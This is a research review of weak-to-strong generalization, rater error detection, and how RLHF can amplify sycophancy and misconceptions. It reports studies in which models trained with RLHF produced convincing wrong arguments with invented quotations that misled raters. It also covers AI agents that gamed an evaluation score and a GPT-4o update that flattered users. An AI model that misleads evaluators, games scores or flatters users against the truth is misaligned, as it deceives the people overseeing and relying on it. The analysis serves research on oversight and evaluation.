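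$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its teacher.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the size of the improvement varied widely by task. Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained by a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered around half the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. The PGR was only about 0.1 when students predicted which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

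That last task is the closest to RLHF, and its result is the least encouraging. It also can't show whether students become more accurate than people, because the "correct" labels were human preferences, so a student that reached the ceiling would only have learned to agree with the raters.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong base model often already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate what the task is. Because the model might have gotten this knowledge from human-written answers to similar questions, they also ran an experiment on photographs, using student models that had learned from images without any labels. The weak teacher identified 56.6% of the images correctly. The best student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. The student had learned useful distinctions from the images themselves, rather than from human judgments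 about them.

### When the student copies the mistakes

The students still learned some of the errors. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required knowing the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers, since larger models should be better able to fit any pattern.

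The most useful results on the circularity problem come from Burns and colleagues, who kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When they chose the errors at random, students could become much more accurate than the labels. When they built the teacher from a subset of the student's internal features, so that the student could easily predict its mistakes, the student improved on it very little. In another version, they made the labels wrong for the longest questions, and the student learned this pattern much faster than an ordinary weak model's errors.

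In the most extreme test, every question included the teacher's opinion on whether the proposed answer was correct, so copying the teacher took no skill. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

A widely documented misconception, such as the learning-styles myth, is probably closer to these easy cases than to random noise. The weak teachers in the main experiments, by contrast, had trained on correct answers and made mistakes because they lacked ability. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is, because future models will be good at predicting human judgements.

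Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by changing the training objective to reward the student for keeping its confident predictions even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But the method assumes that the student's first guess is better than the teacher's label. If the base model has learned the same myth as the raters, rewarding its confidence would entrench the myth. They found that the method sometimes failed to help or did harm, for example on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

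### What later work found

Researchers have since offered several explanations for why students beat weak teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper adds a fourth explanation, the number of examples the teacher labels.

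The mathematical results fit the distinction between scattered and shared errors, though they mostly concern models much simpler than chatbots. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error would quarter the student's. Under other conditions, the student gains nothing. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out a teacher's random variation but is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent. The student may even discard something it could have learned to match the teacher. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on weak labels and trying to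 clean them up first both leave some error that an ideal method would avoid, though the ideal method would take too much computation to use.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) provides a theoretical counterpart to the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. It analyses a small image-recognition network and finds that, when data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early on but can get worse if training continues.

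Most new methods try to identify the labels that the student shouldn't trust. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and used the model's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes how to use a weak model's internal state to predict whether its label is correct, and train the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that better labels and better questions recovered the whole gap for some models on mathematics.

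It's unclear how much of this would apply to human teachers. Nobody can inspect a rater's internal state as they could a small model's, and a rater who holds a misconception may be just as confident as one who is right. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) also considers supervision from people with limited time, which is closer to the human case. It notes that errors in such supervision tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases, so methods designed for random noise may not handle them well.

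The highest score on this kind of test should be read with similar care. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. AI agents based on Claude then recovered 97% in another five days. Calculating that score requires the correct answers, and the agents could repeatedly submit their ideas to an evaluation server, so they had an outside check that would not exist for an error everyone shares. Anthropic also reports that the agents sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways, and concludes that designing good evaluations is now the main bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains later vanished in production.

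### Can we read the model's own estimate of the truth?

Even if a model has learned to repeat its teachers' mistaken views, its internal activity might still reveal more accurate answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method of looking for those answers without human labels.

The method turns each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no". The model reads both, and the researchers record its *activations*, the numbers it computes along the way. They then train a *probe*, a small classifier that converts the activations into a probability that each statement is true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". The training minimises

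$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2$$

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second part discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25.

The method can fail because truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. "Most teachers would agree with this" is also likely to hold for one statement and not for its opposite, so a probe that detects popular opinion can reach an equally low loss. On a question where people share a misconception, that probe would confidently choose the wrong answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the statements, which is the wording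 of "yes" and "no". It then works only if the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge, which it may not be.

Correct labels would solve this problem, but only where somebody has them. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train simple probes on GPT-4-family models, which reached 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% when they retrained the whole model. When they first trained the model on a weak teacher's labels and then fitted the probe with correct answers, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made correct answers easier to extract from the model, but fitting the probe still required correct answers. If teachers who believe in learning styles supplied the labels, the probe would probably learn to detect what teachers believe.

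Even a perfect probe would reveal only the model's best estimate, which may be the myth itself. For some misconceptions, that estimate is probably more accurate than the myth, since the chatbots that Richter and colleagues questioned directly about neuromyths erred less often than educators typically do. Getting those answers took only a direct question, not a probe, but a teacher who already believes the myth has little reason to ask.

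## How well do raters detect errors, and does training make detection harder?

Raters often spend only a few minutes on each answer, so they may miss many checkable errors. A more careful reviewer can go over the same answers to measure how much they miss. Researchers have also tried to find out whether RLHF teaches models to produce errors that raters won't catch, but the best-known experiment on that question is now in dispute.

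### How many factual errors crowdworkers catch

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected answers from four language models asked to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. Paid online workers marked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

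Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting something in the request lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to scores like these would learn to penalize refusals heavily and falsehoods only lightly.

That analysis covers only the factual errors that crowdworkers noticed. To see what they overlooked, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment in which hidden instructions made the models sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

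| Tone of the answer | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the reverse of the correct order. They thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in those answers. Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked did contain an error, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones.

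The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They divided their 300 answers among five sets of instructions, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain the much larger gap between 4.3% and 20.3%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked attention by sometimes showing an answer to a different request, and crowdworkers rated it lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Lack of time is a more likely explanation. The instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for every kind of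 error on the list.

The attention check also showed that general impressions affect judgements of fact. Crowdworkers marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. An assertive tone may have the opposite effect, by making a good first impression that the rater doesn't question.

### When missed errors change the reward

Missing errors doesn't by itself make a reward model favour them. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer $C$ with a wrong one $W$. With probability $d$ the rater detects the error and picks $C$. Otherwise the rater goes by other qualities, such as tone and length, and picks $W$ with probability $s$. The wrong answer then wins with probability

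$$P(W \succ C) = (1-d)\,s$$

If the two answers are equally attractive ($s = 0.5$), the correct answer stays ahead as long as raters catch any errors, so missed errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. If the wrong answer is more attractive, say $s = 0.8$, raters must catch more than $1 - \frac{1}{2s} = 37.5\%$ of the errors to keep the correct answer ahead. At a detection rate of 21%, the wrong answer wins 63% of comparisons and leads by 0.54 in the Bradley-Terry model. At a detection rate of 50%, the correct answer leads by 0.41.

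I made up the value of $s$, and it surely varies by kind of answer. A low detection rate does the most damage when wrong answers are also more appealing. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though they couldn't tell whether raters liked the tone or better answers also sounded more assertive.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's choices between chatbots that search the web, found that users also favoured answers with more citations. An irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as one that supported the claim (the estimated effects were 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users have to open a source to check whether it supports the claim.

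Raters do better when the error is visible in the answer itself. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, though they still favoured longer answers. In *SciArena* (2025), users comparing answers to questions about scientific literature preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and length influenced them less than half as much as it did users of Search Arena. This may be because people who ask such questions know the literature better or care more about whether a source is real.

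Expertise doesn't always help, though. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three communication researchers assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to give higher marks to long answers with many references, even when some references were irrelevant or led nowhere. In the last round, the questions were about things that didn't exist, including a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes as if there were one. None of the evaluators reported this, although they knew the study's purpose.

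The study used three evaluators and 23 questions, which is too few to measure how often this happens, but it gives a better idea of how it happens. The evaluators often disagreed about what they were judging, and some confused accuracy with depth. When one chatbot planned a train journey, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest mark for relevance because it had no timetable, another noticed the same omission but gave a middling mark, and the third gave the highest mark without comment.

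### How much accuracy depends on the task

Other recent results range from fairly good to very poor. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 participants judged items from a set of 40 and were right 81–84% of the time, spending less than two minutes on each. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the researchers screened their crowdworkers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and obvious, but only 24% passed. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgement.

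Summaries are a useful test because raters can check them against the original text without outside knowledge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources and found inconsistencies in 128 of them, about a quarter.

Raters also report errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors and judged only 45.3% of the markings correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. If false alarms fall evenly on good and bad answers, more ratings will average them out, like the random slips in the first section. Missed errors are harder to average out if most raters miss the same ones.

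Some researchers check quality by measuring how often raters agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers sorted texts into categories that trained coders had also used. The crowdworkers consistently agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts on how empathetic a message is, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowdworkers also rated more generously than the experts. Neither study concerned factual errors in chatbots' answers.

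High agreement wouldn't show that raters detect errors, because raters who all overlook an error agree perfectly. Hosking and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.64, which they considered good, on whether answers contained factual errors, but their crowdworkers still missed most of the errors.

When experts write the answer key for a study, it may include their own misconceptions, as TruthfulQA's may. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, describes a test in which raters check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and "high quality human raters" supplied the correct labels. Such studies measure how many checkable errors raters miss, but they don't count the errors that raters and experts share.

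### The experiment on misleading raters

If raters reward a convincing wrong answer as highly as a correct one, RLHF might teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. They called the effect "unintended sophistry" because they were testing whether it would arise without anyone training the model to deceive.

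In the first task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

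The researchers trained the model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, with two reward models. They fitted a general one to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and a task-specific one to people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question.

In the second task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could run the program and write their own tests, and in a pilot they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated the students' testing by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The correlation between that reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the verdicts of different students.

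Each task used 250 questions, and raters did not know which version of the model produced each answer. Accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but approval, the share of answers that raters judged correct, rose in all three settings.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
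| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts all wrong verdicts, including rejections of correct answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, and Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the second row, raters who had the passage did worse than chance when judging answers from the model after RLHF.

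Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The result was not due to a few gullible raters, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. Raters also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer because its made-up quotations included statistics. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. One student was fully confident in a program that passed all four tests the student had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the complete set.

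The researchers also tried a probe, the kind of classifier described in the previous section that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the models in this study, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

All of these errors could be checked. A small group of people with no time limit had determined the correct answers for the passages, and the complete set of tests showed whether the programs were correct. If RLHF made the errors more convincing, more time or better tests would have helped the raters.

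### What the model could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment. When they ran the published code, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), describes what they found next.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument written by the model in training, but not the passage. It could therefore reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them. The model in training did receive a passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to assess whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o rated the passage as insufficient in 86–88% of the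 examples.

Under these conditions, the model could rarely work out the correct answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the only dependable way to earn a higher reward was to argue more persuasively. This problem is more specific than raters having too little time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

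That is a large difference, but it doesn't show which change caused it. When Chandna and colleagues put the two faults back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage clearly mattered for accuracy. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had with the original code. The newer model or the new instructions must have removed that decline. This weakens their claim that the missing information was entirely to blame, though it also suggests that the original result was fragile.

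Their replication has other limits. It covers one of the three settings, and a small computing budget limited them to one training job at a time. The instructions for the repaired reward model describe marks showing which quotations matched the passage word for word. Such an outside check would expose invented quotations. Most importantly, they didn't repeat the human-rater study, so they measured whether the model became more accurate, but not whether its wrong answers became more convincing.

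According to their critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people who evaluate answers in practice don't see everything either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw. A person with three minutes can't read a 15-minute passage, so a reward model trained on that person's verdicts might also reward whatever sounds right. It is a weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model that had to answer, because a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide the evidence from it. An appendix to the original paper lists the inputs without the passage, but the main text presents the set-up as ordinary RLHF and doesn't mention the cuts.

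### What survives the challenge

The dispute casts little doubt on the evidence that raters miss errors. Before any RLHF, Wen and colleagues' raters accepted 41–47% of wrong answers to the passage questions and 30% of wrong programs. The faults in training don't affect those figures, because the raters had the full passage or could run the program. Together with the gap between crowdworkers and experts, the figures are good evidence that raters miss many errors they could have checked.

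It is not settled whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading raters. The programming result is the harder one to attribute to flaws in the setup. There, too, the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases, and it limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task. However, only ten students judged the programs, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The reward was also a stand-in for human ratings, so this wasn't quite ordinary RLHF either.

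When Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. The flawed reward therefore probably caused the misleading arguments. We can't tell from this experiment whether a reward model that had read the passage would have caused them too.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a later experiment whose results are consistent with the original's, though it did not test whether people could detect misleading language. The paper reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In one test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

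Chandna and colleagues say that training on users' feedback has already rewarded AI products for misleading people, which the next section covers. But they question how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements and give the model the information it needs.

Both sides could be partly right, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch. Suppose a model starts with 49% accuracy, as in the repaired experiment, and raters accept 46.7% of its wrong answers, as in the original. About 24% of all its answers are then wrong but accepted. If training raises accuracy to 72% and raters now accept 70.2% of wrong answers, that share falls to about 20%. At 72% accuracy, raters would have to accept more than 85% of wrong answers for the share to exceed its starting level.

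## Does training on ratings strengthen the errors that raters favour?

In theory, a modest majority of raters is enough for training to turn an occasional error into the model's usual answer or almost eliminate it, depending on which answer they prefer. Shapira and colleagues worked out when each happens, starting from the RLHF objective in the first section. The evidence from real models is more mixed, and most of it concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false.

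### How training reweights answers

If training maximised the objective perfectly, the resulting model would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight of the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, training makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the other when β is 1, and 148 times as likely when β is 5. (The base model here is the model just before RLHF, which has usually been through instruction tuning already.)

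Now let $g(y)$ be 1 for answers that repeat some misconception and 0 for all others. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes how often the model repeats the misconception by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is computed over the base model's answers, and it is positive if answers that repeat the misconception have larger weights, on average, than the rest. The misconception becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, and rarer when it is negative. The same holds for any other behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

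If the base model repeats the misconception with probability $p$, and the average weights of false and true answers are $m_1$ and $m_0$, the change equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

When β is small, the weights are close to $1 + \beta r$, so we only need to compare the mean rewards of the two groups. If false answers earn more on average, the misconception spreads.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base model almost always or almost never repeats the misconception. Training of this kind only reweights answers that the base model already gives, so biased ratings can't amplify a misconception that the model never repeats, and accurate ratings can't correct one that it always repeats.

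### A small majority can settle the outcome

The effect is easiest to see when all false answers earn the same reward and all true answers earn the same reward. If raters prefer the false answer in a share $s$ of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and training changes the odds of a false answer as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

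Suppose a base model repeats a misconception 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β is 5. If raters prefer the false answer in 60% of comparisons, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and the rate rises to 66%. If they instead prefer the true answer in 60% of comparisons, training divides the odds by 7.6, and the rate falls to 3%.

| β | Rate if 60% of choices favour the false answer | Rate if 60% favour the true answer |
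|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

Both columns use the same procedure and differ only in whether more or less than half of the raters favour the error. As β rises, the size of the majority matters less, because even a slight majority eventually makes its preferred answer nearly certain. If the raters were Newton and Miah's academics, 58% of whom believed in learning styles, training at β = 5 would raise the error rate from 20% to 56%. If they were the British schoolteachers, 93% of whom believed in them, it would rise above 99.99%.

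Training changes a confident base model much less. If the model repeated the misconception 99% of the time and raters preferred the truth in 60% of comparisons, it would still repeat the misconception 93% of the time after training at β = 5. If it repeated the misconception only once in a thousand answers and raters preferred the misconception in 60% of comparisons, the rate would stay below 1%.

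These figures are for an ideal case with unlimited ratings, a reward model that can fit them exactly and perfect optimisation. Real training meets none of these conditions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could change the predicted effects.

### How rater bias enters the reward

Only comparisons between a false answer and a true one can train the reward model to favour false answers or true ones. Shapira and colleagues therefore define rater bias as the average, over these mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the false answer. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward for false answers minus the mean reward for true ones. If the model can only approximate those choices, a bias that is large enough compared with the approximation error still produces a gap in the same direction.

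Counting which answer wins more often isn't always enough to predict the effect of training, because the log-odds give great weight to heavy defeats. For example, nine in ten false answers might beat the true one 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99% of the time. Raters would then choose the false answer in 54% of comparisons, but the mean reward for false answers would be 0.09 lower than for the true one. Very light training would make false answers slightly rarer. Training at β = 5 would nearly eliminate the absurd ones and promote the plausible ones. The share of false answers would then rise from 20% to 63%, although a developer who compared only mean rewards would have expected it to fall.

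Raters may favour agreement for two reasons. They may know the user is wrong but choose an answer that agrees because it seems kind or supportive. This bias depends on what the user says, so raters could reward agreement with people on opposite sides of the same question, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score agreement highly. Raters may also share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe, in which case they would favour the error even if the user had expressed no opinion.

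Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, since that person shares the beliefs in the prompt. Using raters who didn't write the prompt should help when the belief is unusual, but it would help much less with the belief in learning styles, because a randomly chosen teacher probably holds it too.

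Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that comparisons record which answer raters judged better but not why, so training can reinforce an error even if raters don't like it, as long as it tends to appear in good answers.

### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models prefer agreement. They took factual questions from sources including TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's earlier answer by asking whether it was sure.

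For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The endorsing answers had a higher mean reward on 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

So these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but training still pushes the model towards the error on the others. The researchers got the two sets of answers by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions may have changed the tone as well as the content. Some of the gap could therefore come from the reward models giving higher scores to an encouraging style.

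They then tested whether the reward gap predicts how selecting for high reward changes the answers. They used *best-of-N* selection instead of training a model. A different model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where endorsements had scored higher than corrections, and less often on prompts where corrections had scored higher. A version of the same model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before it, as we would expect if the prompts that favoured endorsements outweighed the others.

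Like TruthfulQA, the experiment covers only questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure how often reward models favour mistakes that nobody has identified.

### A penalty on agreement

The remedy Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

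$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with a 60% majority for the false answer, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the lead that the raters gave that answer. This cancels the lead, and the rate returns from 66% to 20%. Where raters favour the true answer, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model did, the resulting model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF model in KL divergence. The relative probabilities within each group of answers stay as RLHF set them, so the model keeps what the raters taught it about clarity or tone.

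However, the guarantee is only that the penalised model won't repeat the myth more often than the base model does. If the base model repeated it 90% of the time, the penalised model could too. A larger penalty would lower the rate. Doubling the penalty in the example would bring the rate down to 3%, but the result would no longer be the smallest possible change.

Applying either penalty requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief. A developer who penalised agreement on every prompt would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer could look up the answer for a well-known myth, but if the people labelling the prompts shared the error, they would mark the belief as true and the penalty would never apply.

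The developer also needs a program that detects agreement, which can be hard to recognise. For example, a reply that helps a teacher plan lessons for visual learners accepts the false belief behind the request without stating it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take too much computation, so the developer would use one penalty for all false-belief prompts. This holds down average agreement but may let agreement rise on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

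### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

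A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but the ones it used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

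Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict this, since people who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own messages. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much of the change the ratings caused.

The episode also differs from a shared error because people noticed the problem quickly. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback, including from users, that the behaviour was wrong. People may reward a single flattering answer but object to repeated flattery. If so, ratings of single answers would miss a fault that the same people could recognise in the model's overall behaviour.

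### Do people generally prefer agreement?

The usual evidence that ratings cause sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, describing each pair of answers by 23 features and estimating how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers. Training on ratings can therefore strengthen or weaken an error, depending on which preference is stronger for a given question.

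In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. An AI grader assessed users' claims in three sets of human comparisons and scored how far each answer validated them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

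| Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators from five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two answers most often validated the user to the same degree. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement was deserved because the user's claim was correct. But a reward model could still learn from those cases to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

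The last column varies most. People on Chatbot Arena, who usually rate answers to their own questions, strongly favoured answers that validated invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured them. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models. Changing the raters and their task may therefore reduce the bias.

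The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. That is good agreement, but the grader and the labellers could still make the same errors.

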